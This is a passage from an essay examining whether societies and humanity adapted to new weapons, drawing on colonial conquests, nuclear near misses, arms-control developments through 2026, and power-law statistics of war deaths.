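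However, the usual list of states leaves out most of those that European empires conquered. The Correlates of War project, the standard source for statistical work on war, lists 23 states in 1820, all of them in Europe and the Americas. The political scientists Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths count about 219. According to Asian Review of Books' *Before Colonization*, the counts differ mainly because the standard list requires a state to have hosted diplomats from both Britain and France. Fazal observes that Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab but never opened missions there, and that an invasion often followed. The diplomatic requirement therefore excluded many of the states most likely to be conquered.

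By the First World War the two lists nearly agree, because colonial empires had absorbed most of the states that appear only on the longer one. Rorotoko's *Before Colonization* (2025) calls this possibly "the largest state extinction event in history". Butcher and Griffiths's *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2* (2020) lists 120 entries added to their earlier count. All had ended by 1944, and 56 ended between 1880 and 1914, including Benin, which fell to a British expedition in 1897.

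Even these entries are not all states destroyed by superior weapons. Twelve are small German states that ended in 1866, when Prussia reorganized northern Germany. Lübeck, for example, lost its independent foreign policy, but its citizens otherwise lived much as before. Determining what weapons did requires looking at particular conquests.

### Mexico, Sudan and New Zealand

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 16 horses, a few cannon and some early handguns. Two years later he had destroyed Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec empire and one of the largest cities in the world. But the Aztecs had already beaten the same weapons once, in June 1520, when they drove Cortés out of the city and killed hundreds of his men and many more of his local allies. Their eventual defeat is therefore not a clear case of gunpowder defeating people who had never seen it.

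Before Cortés came back, smallpox, which was new to the Americas, reached the city in late 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the new emperor. For the siege of 1521, Cortés assembled about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other peoples who hated Aztec rule. Spanish weapons still mattered, because steel swords and horses gave small groups of Spaniards a great advantage in open fighting, and thirteen small ships armed with cannon cut off the island city's food. But the ships also depended on his allies, since thousands of Tlaxcalan porters had carried them over the mountains in pieces.

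Disease was by far the largest killer afterwards. Estimates of central Mexico's population in 1519 range from about five million to twenty-five million, and a century later only one or two million people were left. Better tactics against guns would have prevented few of these deaths. The Tlaxcalans had sided with the Spanish and kept some privileges under their rule, but the epidemics killed many of them too.

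Weapons explain much more of what happened at Omdurman, in Sudan, on 2 September 1898. About 50,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state, an Islamic state founded by a rebellion against Egyptian rule, attacked some 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops under Herbert Kitchener. His artillery opened fire at nearly 3,000 yards, followed by Maxim guns and rifles as the attackers came closer. Almost none reached his line. At least 10,000 Mahdists died, compared with fewer than fifty of Kitchener's men.

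The Mahdists knew about modern firearms. They had wiped out a British-led Egyptian army of about 10,000 in 1883, captured Khartoum in 1885, and taken thousands of rifles and many cannon. But they had no dependable foreign supplier, and the ammunition they made themselves was poor. Their ruler, the Khalifa Abdallahi, also chose to attack in daylight across open ground, where Kitchener's weapons were most effective. A night attack might have gone better.

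Kitchener's victory also took two years of preparation. His engineers built a railway across 230 miles of desert to supply an army deep inside Sudan, and gunboats supported him from the Nile. Famine had weakened the Mahdist state around 1890. In 1897 its soldiers massacred members of the Ja'aliyin, a people living along the river, and many survivors joined the British side. Machine guns and artillery explain the huge difference in deaths at Omdurman, but transport and politics do more to explain why a battle was fought there at all.

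New Zealand comes closer to a controlled comparison, because the two sides in the Musket Wars had the same language, customs and ways of fighting. The Ngāpuhi, a Māori people of the far north, got muskets early from European traders. At first the guns did them little good. In about 1807 their enemies ambushed them and charged while they were reloading. Hongi Hika, who survived that defeat, concluded that he needed many more guns. He travelled to England in 1820, and on the way home he exchanged many of the presents he had received there for muskets in Sydney. From 1821 he led expeditions against peoples who had few guns or none, and killed or enslaved thousands.

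Common estimates put Māori deaths in the Musket Wars, from about 1807 to the early 1840s, at around 20,000, in a population of perhaps 100,000. Both numbers are rough because nobody was counting at the time and introduced diseases were also killing Māori. The historian Angela Ballara argues that the wars grew out of older quarrels and customs, and that muskets made them deadlier. Potatoes, another European import, also contributed by feeding war parties on long journeys.

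The peoples who survived the early attacks adapted quickly. They grew flax and potatoes to trade for muskets, and they rebuilt their fortified villages with trenches and covered firing positions. By the mid-1830s most had enough guns to inflict heavy losses on attackers, so adaptation took roughly fifteen years. The new forts also worked against Europeans. In 1845 defenders at Ōhaeawai, in the north, drove back a British assault. But the British kept bringing in more soldiers and settlers, and after the wars of the 1860s the colonial government confiscated huge areas of Māori land.

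The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, had no time to adapt to muskets. In late 1835 about 900 people from two Māori groups, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived with muskets on a ship they had commandeered. Earlier fighting had pushed them out of their own lands. The Moriori, who had a long-standing law against killing, met and decided not to resist. The invaders killed about 300 of some 1,700 Moriori and enslaved the others. By 1862, after years of slavery, disease and despair, only 101 Moriori were still alive.

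No list of dead states includes these peoples. Butcher and Griffiths count a polity only if it had at least 10,000 people. The date of a state's death can also reveal little about what happened to its people. In their data, the Ngāpuhi, Waikato and two other Māori polities all end on 28 October 1835, when northern chiefs signed a declaration of independence for a united New Zealand. Most of the killing happened before then, and those dates don't reflect it.

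### Japan and Ethiopia

Some societies did catch up. When American warships forced their way into Edo Bay in 1853, Japan's government could not keep them out. The country's coastal guns were antiquated, and its warrior class was trained to fight with swords. Japan also had a warning in the news of China's defeat by Britain in 1842. British ships bombarded Kagoshima in 1863, and a Western fleet destroyed the batteries at Shimonoseki in 1864. Satsuma and Chōshū, the two domains that had been attacked, responded by buying Western arms. In 1865 Chōshū obtained more than 7,000 rifles through a Scottish merchant in Nagasaki.

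The domains overthrew the shogun in 1868. The new government abolished the domains three years later, introduced conscription in 1873 and built its own arsenals. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. No great power tried to conquer Japan in the about forty years between the first American visit and its first major foreign war. Western governments mostly wanted trade and had wars and rivalries elsewhere. Japan's reformers also began with a dense, fairly literate population that was used to paying taxes.

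Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia had less of all this but used it well. He bought rifles from French and Russian sources and even from Italy, which hoped to make Ethiopia a protectorate. When Italy invaded, he united regional rulers who had often fought one another. On 1 March 1896, about 100,000 Ethiopians, most with firearms, met fewer than 18,000 Italian and Eritrean troops at Adwa. The Italian side lost about 6,000 dead and several thousand prisoners, and the Ethiopians lost perhaps 4,000 to 7,000 dead. Italy recognized Ethiopia's independence that October.

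The dates in this table are approximate, because a society might have had earlier warnings that it ignored.

| Society | Early warning | Decisive test | Time to prepare | Source of modern weapons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aztec empire | 1519 | 1521 | 2 years | None | Destroyed |
| Moriori | 1835 | 1835 | Weeks | None | Killed or enslaved |
| Mahdist Sudan | 1883 | 1898 | 15 years | Mostly captured | Destroyed |
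| Ethiopia | 1875, Egyptian invasion | 1896 | 21 years | Italy, France, Russia | Survived until 1936 |
| Japan | 1853 | 1894–95 | 41 years | Western traders, then its own arsenals | Survived |

Time alone was not enough, since Sudan had almost as much as Ethiopia. Ethiopia's great advantage was that rival European powers would sell it weapons, and Menelik kept his regional rulers together when it mattered. Five cases cannot prove that suppliers and a capable state made the difference, but they suggest that adaptation depended heavily on what other powers wanted, which a threatened society could influence only a little.

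Ethiopia's success was also limited to one generation of weapons. Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft, tanks and mustard gas, and took the capital within eight months. Ethiopia regained its independence in 1941, when British and Ethiopian forces drove the Italians out.

Optimists can fairly cite Japan and Ethiopia as societies that adapted in time, but both used their new strength against weaker neighbours. Japan took over the Ryukyu kingdom in 1879 and annexed Korea in 1910. Menelik's armies conquered several kingdoms to the south of Ethiopia, including Gomma, Gera and Gumma, which are all on Butcher and Griffiths's list of states that ended.

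### The survivors' archives

The evidence for optimism comes mostly from the histories of states that survived. Surviving armies keep their files, and their staff colleges have officers study old mistakes, which is how historians can follow Britain's use of tanks month by month. Much of the evidence on Omdurman also comes from British officers, and no Mahdist war ministry survived to publish its own account. One of those officers, Winston Churchill, rode in a cavalry charge there and published a two-volume history the following year.

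Conquerors also carried off records or let them decay. In 1897 the British soldiers who captured Benin City took thousands of bronzes and other objects from the palace, including plaques depicting the court's kings, warriors and ceremonies. Much of the kingdom's record of its own past ended up in European museums. Hardly any of the Aztecs' painted books from before the conquest survive.

The result is survivorship bias, as in the lists of harmless inventions that technological optimists cite. Historians who study how states adapted to the machine gun, but look only at states with intact archives, will find that nearly all of them eventually adapted. Butcher and Griffiths have gone a long way toward correcting this bias by recovering hundreds of missing states, but scholars know much less about what those states tried before they fell. Some probably adapted well and lost anyway, as Ethiopia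 did in 1936.

### The species, the state and the people

An optimist can reply that these conquests are beside the point, because the claim was only that humanity would survive. The reply is correct on that narrow claim, since none of these conquests came close to ending the species.

But both sides in these conquests were human, so humanity would have survived whoever won, whether or not the weaker side adapted to the weapons. Even if Japan and Ethiopia had also fallen, there would have been more people in 1900 than in 1800. Optimists therefore can't cite the conquests as examples of adaptation saving humanity, nor can pessimists cite them as examples of a new weapon nearly wiping it out. The conquests would be relevant to the fate of the species only if humanity as a whole were the weaker side, and no weapon has ever put it in that position.

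The claim that humanity as a whole copes with new weapons is also not much use to any particular society. The standard list of states omits around 200 that existed in 1820, and most of those had lost their independence by the early twentieth century. Someone who predicted in 1820 that humanity would cope with whatever weapons came next would have been right, but the kingdom of Benin still fell within eighty years.

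Optimists have a stronger reply: peoples often outlive their states and sometimes get them back. Fazal reports that about half of the states that died violently since 1816 later returned, and that nationalist resistance was an important predictor of their return. Poland reappeared in 1918, 123 years after the final partition. Māori numbers fell to about 42,000 in 1896, but close to a million people in New Zealand now have Māori ancestry. Moriori descendants signed a settlement with the New Zealand government in 2020. These recoveries show that even a catastrophic defeat need not be permanent, but they took generations, so most of the people who suffered the defeats never saw them.

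In Fazal's data, conquest and occupation almost stopped after the Second World War, when governments banned taking territory by force in the United Nations Charter. This may be the most encouraging fact in the record of state death, since it shows that institutions can make weak states safer. Fazal also credits fear of nuclear war and the growth of trade, which made conquest less profitable, so it is hard to say how much the ban achieved alone. The political scientist Douglas Lemke, whose work Kinstler discusses, thinks it did little for states outside the developed world, which kept dying at about the same rate, mostly from attacks by rebels and other non-state forces.

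The rule also depends on strong states being willing to obey and enforce it. Fazal points out that Woodrow Wilson could champion territorial integrity more easily because the United States had already finished its own conquests, including those of Native American lands. Soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, she warned that the states bordering great powers would face the highest risk of extinction if other governments let such conquests stand.

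## Nuclear weapons and the record of near misses

Wars fought with muskets or machine guns usually had a winner, but a full nuclear war might not. Of the weapons in the track-record argument, only nuclear weapons could plausibly have ended civilisation, so their history is the closest thing we have to a test of whether humanity can survive such a weapon unprepared. It is only one case, and it is still going on after 81 years.

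### How the safeguards arrived

American bombers destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, killing between 110,000 and 210,000 people by most estimates. In June 1946 the United States proposed, through Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, an international authority that would manage or inspect all dangerous atomic work. The authority could punish violators, and no great power could veto the penalty. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto, and by the end of the year the plan had effectively failed.

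The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, about four years before the date American intelligence had thought most likely. By 1962 the two countries had close to 30,000 nuclear weapons, most of them American. They had no treaty limiting the number and no quick way for their leaders to talk. That October, American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba, and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. One of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington in readable form. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. The next year the two governments set up a hotline, originally a teleprinter link.

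In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, partly because allied soldiers had easy access to some of the weapons. Nobody can arm a locked weapon without the code. But installing a lock doesn't guarantee that people will use it properly. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that the Air Force kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force denies this.

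The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, and commits the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. The 1972 agreements froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers and restricted missile defences. Restricting defences was meant to preserve each side's ability to retaliate, so that neither would gain by striking first.

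| Safeguard | Date | Years after Hiroshima | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded locks on American weapons in Europe | 1962 | 17 | In use |
| Washington–Moscow hotline | 1963 | 18 | Still exists |
| Ban on tests in the air, under water and in space | 1963 | 18 | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Signed 1968, in force 1970 | 23–25 | In force |
| Limits on missile defences | 1972 | 27 | United States withdrew in 2002 |
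| Limits on long-range missiles | 1972 | 27 | Last successor expired in February 2026 |
| Ban on all nuclear tests | Signed 1996 | 51 | Never entered into force |

These are long delays for such a dangerous weapon. Still, governments built these safeguards without having to learn from a nuclear war, whereas armies learned to deal with machine guns by losing hundreds of thousands of men. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also seems to have worked better than people expected. In 1963 Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but in 2026 there are nine. This record is the best evidence in the history of weapons that people can adapt to a danger before it destroys them. How strong that evidence is depends on how close they came to disaster in the meantime.

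### Goldsboro, 1961

Early American bombs were safe because crews kept the nuclear material separate from the explosives until they needed it. In the late 1950s the United States introduced bombs with the nuclear material sealed inside, ready for immediate use. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor" because a bomb had four separate controls. If each control failed independently once in a hundred times, all four would fail together once in a hundred million times, but an accident can defeat several controls at once.

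On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The breakup pulled out safety pins that only the crew was supposed to remove. One bomb then went through nearly its whole arming sequence. Its generator supplied power, its pressure switches and timer operated, its parachute opened, and when it hit the ground it sent a firing signal. A single low-voltage switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still in the safe position and prevented a nuclear explosion.

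*The final switch*, by the historian Wellerstein (2013), quotes engineers from Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the safety engineering in American bombs, who reported that switches of this type had operated by accident in some thirty other incidents. The impact turned the second bomb's switch to "armed" but also damaged the switch's contacts. That bomb was further from exploding than the first, because its parachute had not opened and an earlier step in the sequence had failed.

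The evidence for this near miss is very good. Engineers examined the parts within weeks, and later Sandia reviews agree on the main facts. It is less clear that an explosion would have led to war. A 1959 Sandia study had warned that people might mistake an accident for the start of a nuclear attack, but Wellerstein points out that a single bomb in North Carolina would have been an odd first strike.

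After several more accidents, American officials set a new standard in the late 1960s that limited the yearly risk of an accidental nuclear explosion to one in a million for the whole arsenal. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts found that they could not calculate whether the existing weapons met it. Senior officials applied the track-record argument to the bombs themselves. Since no accidental nuclear explosion had ever happened, they decided that more studies and gradual improvements would be enough. This alarmed the experts, who went on to identify four types of weapon that needed urgent attention.

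### Submarine B-59, 1962

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships and aircraft were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to the National Security Archive (2012), its captain, Valentin Savitsky, had oral instructions to use the torpedo if the Americans attacked the submarine and breached its hull. The Americans dropped small explosive charges as a signal to surface. Washington had described the signal to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the submarine commanders later said they never received the message.

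B-59 surfaced that night because its batteries were exhausted. American aircraft flew as low as 20 metres above it with searchlights on and fired their cannon past it. According to the National Security Archive's reconstruction (2022), Savitsky thought war had begun, ordered an emergency dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. He could not get below quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

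The evidence for what Savitsky said is much weaker than the evidence about Goldsboro. Arkhipov spoke publicly about the incident only once, in 1997, and avoided both the nuclear question and his own role. By then Savitsky had died. The story of the blocked stairway comes from a 2012 interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine. Vadim Orlov, the radio officer whose account first made the incident public, was aboard B-59 but did not witness the exchange between Savitsky and Arkhipov. This evidence does not support a popular version in which three officers voted and Arkhipov alone refused to fire.

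It is well established that an exhausted captain with a nuclear torpedo faced what looked like an attack. Nobody knows how close he came to firing it, or whether Kennedy would have used nuclear weapons in response to the loss of a ship.

The incident also produced no lessons for decades, because the commanders left it out of the report they drafted for Moscow and the Americans did not know that anything unusual had happened.

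### False warnings, 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet attack. Simulation software had somehow fed into the live warning system. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board.

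Officers stopped the alarm by checking it against the warning satellites and radars, which they noticed within about a minute were working normally but had detected no missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained this to President Carter in a memorandum attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). He wrote that officers had judged the warning false in less than six minutes, and that nobody had raised the alert level of any American nuclear forces. According to a US Air Force history page, *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, contradicts Brown, writing that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown's account is more detailed and dates from the month of the incident, although he had an obvious interest in reassuring the president.

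Brown concluded that the warning system was fundamentally sound and told Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had made another such incident impossible. Seven months later, on 3 and 6 June 1980, a different fault caused more false warnings. A NORAD computer put the digit 2 in messages that should have reported zero missiles, so commanders saw warnings of 2 and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent computer chip. Satellites and radars again showed nothing unusual, and commanders called off the alert.

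The best-known story from these alarms is less certain than the alarms. Robert Gates wrote in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told him about a call at three in the morning reporting 2,200 incoming missiles. Brzezinski was about to telephone the president when another call told him it was a mistake. The National Security Archive placed the call in November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980.

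The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes another false alarm, a warning on 3 October 1979 that a submarine off Oregon had launched a missile. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, said it made him wonder how to use the "remaining four or five minutes".

### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. Rodriguez, introducing a podcast interview with the military analyst Paul Scharre, recounts that Petrov had a "funny feeling" and reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warning.

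Petrov's decision mattered, but Rodriguez goes too far in writing that following the protocol would almost certainly have triggered a retaliatory strike. Petrov had no authority to launch anything. A warning would have gone to senior commanders, who could have waited for ground radars to confirm it. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, therefore doubts that Petrov single-handedly prevented a war. But tension was high. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and its leaders feared a surprise attack. Much of the story rests on what Petrov and a retired Soviet general said in the 1990s, and Russia has not released the records that would settle what happened.

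### Deterrence or luck

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that deterrence explains the long peace between nuclear powers. He reasoned that leaders start wars when they expect to win something without losing too much. Even a few nuclear weapons that survive a first strike can destroy the attacker's cities, and a leader doesn't need subtle judgment to see that such a loss would be unbearable. Waltz concluded that nuclear weapons make even reckless leaders cautious, and that their gradual spread might make the world safer. In his favour, the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other openly on a large scale, despite four decades of hostility. John Mueller disagrees, and thinks the memory of two world wars would have kept the superpowers from fighting a third even without nuclear weapons.

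In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan studied the organisations that operate nuclear weapons rather than the leaders who command them. He found that the American military had a disturbing number of accidents and false warnings during the Cuban crisis. On 28 October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. A satellite had come over the horizon while the radar station was running a test tape that simulated an attack. NORAD made a similar mistake in 1979. Sagan argues that complicated organisations produce such accidents however hard they try to prevent them, because their parts interact in ways nobody planned. They also learn little from the accidents, since officials protect their reputations by blaming a cheap chip or a single careless person.

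Waltz's theory is about why leaders do not choose nuclear war, but the near misses mostly involved faulty machines and misunderstandings. Waltz could reply that a leader who receives a doubtful warning has strong reason to wait, which is roughly what happened in 1979 and 1980. But Sagan argues that those false alarms might have ended worse during a political crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. Deterrence also creates some of the danger, because it requires keeping weapons ready to fire, which makes them harder to keep safe. For this reason, Sandia's 1959 study called nuclear safety "a matter of playing percentages."

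Benoît Pelopidas, in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), argues that luck also helped avert nuclear disaster, and that officials and scholars rarely take it seriously. He counts an outcome as lucky when controls failed or did not exist, yet disaster did not follow. Officials who come through a crisis tend to credit good management. This creates an illusion of control, so they see little need to change anything.

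Anyone can call a safeguard lucky after it has worked, so it helps to ask whether somebody put it there for that purpose. NORAD had separate satellites and radars partly so that officers could check one warning against another, and they worked every time. The switch at Goldsboro was also meant to prevent an explosion, but it was an unreliable type. On B-59, the blocked stairway was not meant to restrain the captain, and Arkhipov was aboard because he helped command the brigade. Good design therefore explains more about the outcome of the false alarms than about Goldsboro, and very little about B-59.

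### Estimates of the yearly risk

The people who managed the Cuban missile crisis disagreed widely about how dangerous it was. Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought the risk of nuclear escalation might have been as high as one in a hundred.

Researchers who estimate the yearly risk of nuclear war often divide the path to war into stages. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer best known for cryptography, did this in 2008 for crises like the one over Cuba. He counted three events in fifty years that could have started such a crisis, or 6 percent a year, and assumed that a third of such events would become a crisis. He guessed that 10 to 50 percent of crises would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that 10 to 50 percent of those uses would lead to full-scale war. Multiplying these probabilities gives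 a yearly risk of 0.02 to 0.5 percent. Hellman thought the total risk was higher, perhaps about 1 percent a year, because war could start in other ways.

Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler (2013) estimated the risk that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false alarm. They used public records of American warnings from 1977 to 1983 to estimate how often serious alarms occur, and combined that estimate with assumptions about how often leaders would believe one. Their central estimate was roughly 1 percent a year, with a plausible range of about 0.02 to 7 percent. At 1 percent a year, the chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without such a launch would have been about 44 percent.

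The Forecasting Research Institute (2024) surveyed 110 specialists and 41 forecasters with strong records on other questions. The typical specialist gave a 5 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045, and the typical forecaster gave 1 percent. Spread evenly over the period, these figures come to about 0.24 and 0.05 percent a year.

These numbers measure different events, so it makes little sense to average them. The models also rely on guesses for their most important input, how often a false alarm would lead leaders to launch missiles. Researchers can count false alarms, but none has ever led to a launch. In 2018 Baum and two colleagues catalogued 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war and described 14 ways one could start, but they declined to estimate the total probability. The estimates make it hard to argue that the risk is practically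 zero, but they do not show that humanity was lucky to survive.

### Arms control in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and provided for inspections, but these stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein's podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) discussed a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the main limits. The American government wants a new agreement that includes China.

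Limits have lapsed before, between the expiry of an earlier treaty in December 2009 and the start of New START in February 2011, but negotiations were already well advanced. No negotiations were under way in late 2026. In September the Kremlin said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

Other agreements are under strain. Goodman (2026) reports in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree at their review conference in May because of a dispute over Iran. The 2015 and 2022 conferences also ended in deadlock.

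The United States accuses China of carrying out a small nuclear test in June 2020. In October 2026 the US mission to the UN called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). The same month, officials from the five recognised nuclear powers met privately in New York, but none of their governments has said what the talks produced.

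On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. Before the meeting, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that the three countries were discussing limits on AI in nuclear arsenals, but their declaration included no specific steps to manage nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any talks, an omission that an optimist could point to.

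Much of the adaptation to nuclear weapons is still in place. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, modern bombs are much safer than those at Goldsboro, and the global stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. When a treaty ends, the weapons that governments dismantled under it stay dismantled, but governments can add new ones. Without inspections, each side also knows less about what the other is doing and has more reason to assume the worst.

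The adaptation is therefore incomplete, and the part that depends on agreement between rivals is weakening. A better switch built into a bomb keeps working when relations between governments are bad, but a treaty depends on governments still wanting it. In Shenzhen the three presidents repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985. Two years later, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to abolish a whole class of missiles. The five recognised nuclear powers endorsed the same sentence in January 2022, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the next month.

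## What war statistics show

Individual cases cannot show whether war in general has grown more or less dangerous as weapons have improved, so researchers study datasets covering hundreds of wars. If people have become better at living with powerful weapons, large wars should have become rarer or smaller, and some scholars believe they have.

### What the datasets count

The Correlates of War project publishes the most widely used list of wars, which includes interstate wars only if they caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. The project's list of states leaves out most of those that European empires conquered. *Monitoring Trends in Global Combat* (Lacina and Gleditsch, 2005) criticizes academics and journalists for often mixing up three totals: soldiers killed, everyone killed in the fighting, and everyone who died because of the war, including from hunger and disease. For the Second World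 War, Correlates of War records 16,634,907 deaths, nearly all of them soldiers, while *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) uses a figure of about 73 million.

Military deaths are easier to count than civilian deaths, which is a good reason to use them, but they leave out the many civilians killed in conflicts. *Conflict trends* (Rustad 2026) reports that governments and armed groups killed 76,500 people in one-sided attacks on civilians in 2025, up from 14,200 the year before.

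Researchers also have to decide whether to divide by population. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed about 13 million people by one estimate, less than a fifth of the toll of the Second World War. Scaled up to the world population of 2015, the rebellion's toll becomes about 390 million and the Second World War's about 230 million, so the medieval war is now much the larger. (The 13 million is doubtful anyway. It comes from Chinese tax censuses, which may have shrunk because the rebellion left fewer officials to collect taxes.)

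War deaths per head of world population are the natural measure of one person's risk and of how close a war came to threatening the species. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, objects that dividing by world population assumes that violence grows in proportion to it, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Because the population has grown so much, per-head figures nearly always show a decline, even if wars have stayed the same size.

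The number of states counted also affects whether war seems to have declined. Some scholars divide the number of wars by the number of pairs of states that could fight each other. The standard list has 23 states in 1820, which make 253 pairs, while today's 193 members of the United Nations make more than 18,000. With the same number of wars, the rate per pair would fall by almost 99 percent. But if there were about 219 states in 1820, as Butcher and Griffiths count, the number of pairs has fallen since then, and the decline disappears.

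Lists of wars have gaps too. The political scientist Dan Reiter and his colleagues found several wars since 1945 that were missing from the Correlates of War list, including one between France and Tunisia in 1961 (Reiter 2020, *Only the Dead and the Future of War*). Correlates of War also leaves Omdurman off its interstate list because it does not recognize the Mahdist state.

### Pinker's long peace

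The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case that violence of every kind, from homicide to war between states, has fallen over the long run in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). His main evidence on war was the "long peace" since 1945, in which the great powers stopped fighting each other directly and wars between states became less common. The economist Michael Spagat points out that Pinker described a jagged and reversible decline, most of it after 1945, and thought that human nature had hardly changed, though critics often attack him for claiming that humans are steadily becoming gentler. Pinker attributed the decline to changes in people's surroundings, especially through trade and strong states that keep order.

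The death counts up to the early 2000s support him. *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle* (Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett, 2006) found that a person's risk of dying in battle fell significantly after the Second World War and again after the Cold War. Few scholars dispute that the decades after 1945 were much less deadly than the three before them. Scholars disagree about whether the danger itself fell or people were lucky.

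### Why a calm period proves little

It is hard to tell luck from progress because war sizes have a heavy tail, meaning a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths. Clauset imagines human heights following the same pattern, with the average American still 1.7 metres tall. About 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past them in random order might see thousands of tiny people and conclude that giants did not exist.

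War sizes roughly follow a power law, a pattern the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson noticed in the 1940s. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, Clauset's estimate implies that the chance of a war exceeding a given toll is inversely proportional to the toll raised to the power 0.53, which is close to its square root. Wars at least ten times as deadly are therefore only about three times rarer. By the square-root rule, out of 1,000 wars that each kill at least 10,000 people, about 316 would kill at least 100,000 and about 100 would kill at least a million.

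| Battle deaths of at least | Number of wars |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 316 |
| 1 million | 100 |
| 10 million | 32 |
| 100 million | 10 |

Each row of the table has about a third as many wars as the row above, but they are ten times as deadly, so together they kill about three times as many people. Most of the expected deaths therefore come from very rare wars. A sample of 20 wars from this table would have a slightly better than even chance of including none that killed 10 million people, and the average death toll in such a sample would be far too low.

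The bottom row is an extrapolation, since no war on record has killed 100 million soldiers. Wars that large might be rarer than the pattern implies, because states run out of soldiers or surrender first. They might also be more common than it implies if a weapon could kill far more people than its users intended.

### Three tests of the long peace

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), Clauset asks whether the long peace could be due to luck, with no change in the underlying danger of war. The study covers 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003, and counts a war as large if it falls in the top quarter by battle deaths, which means at least 26,625. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, about one every 2.7 years, but only five began from 1940 to 2003, about one every 12.8 years.

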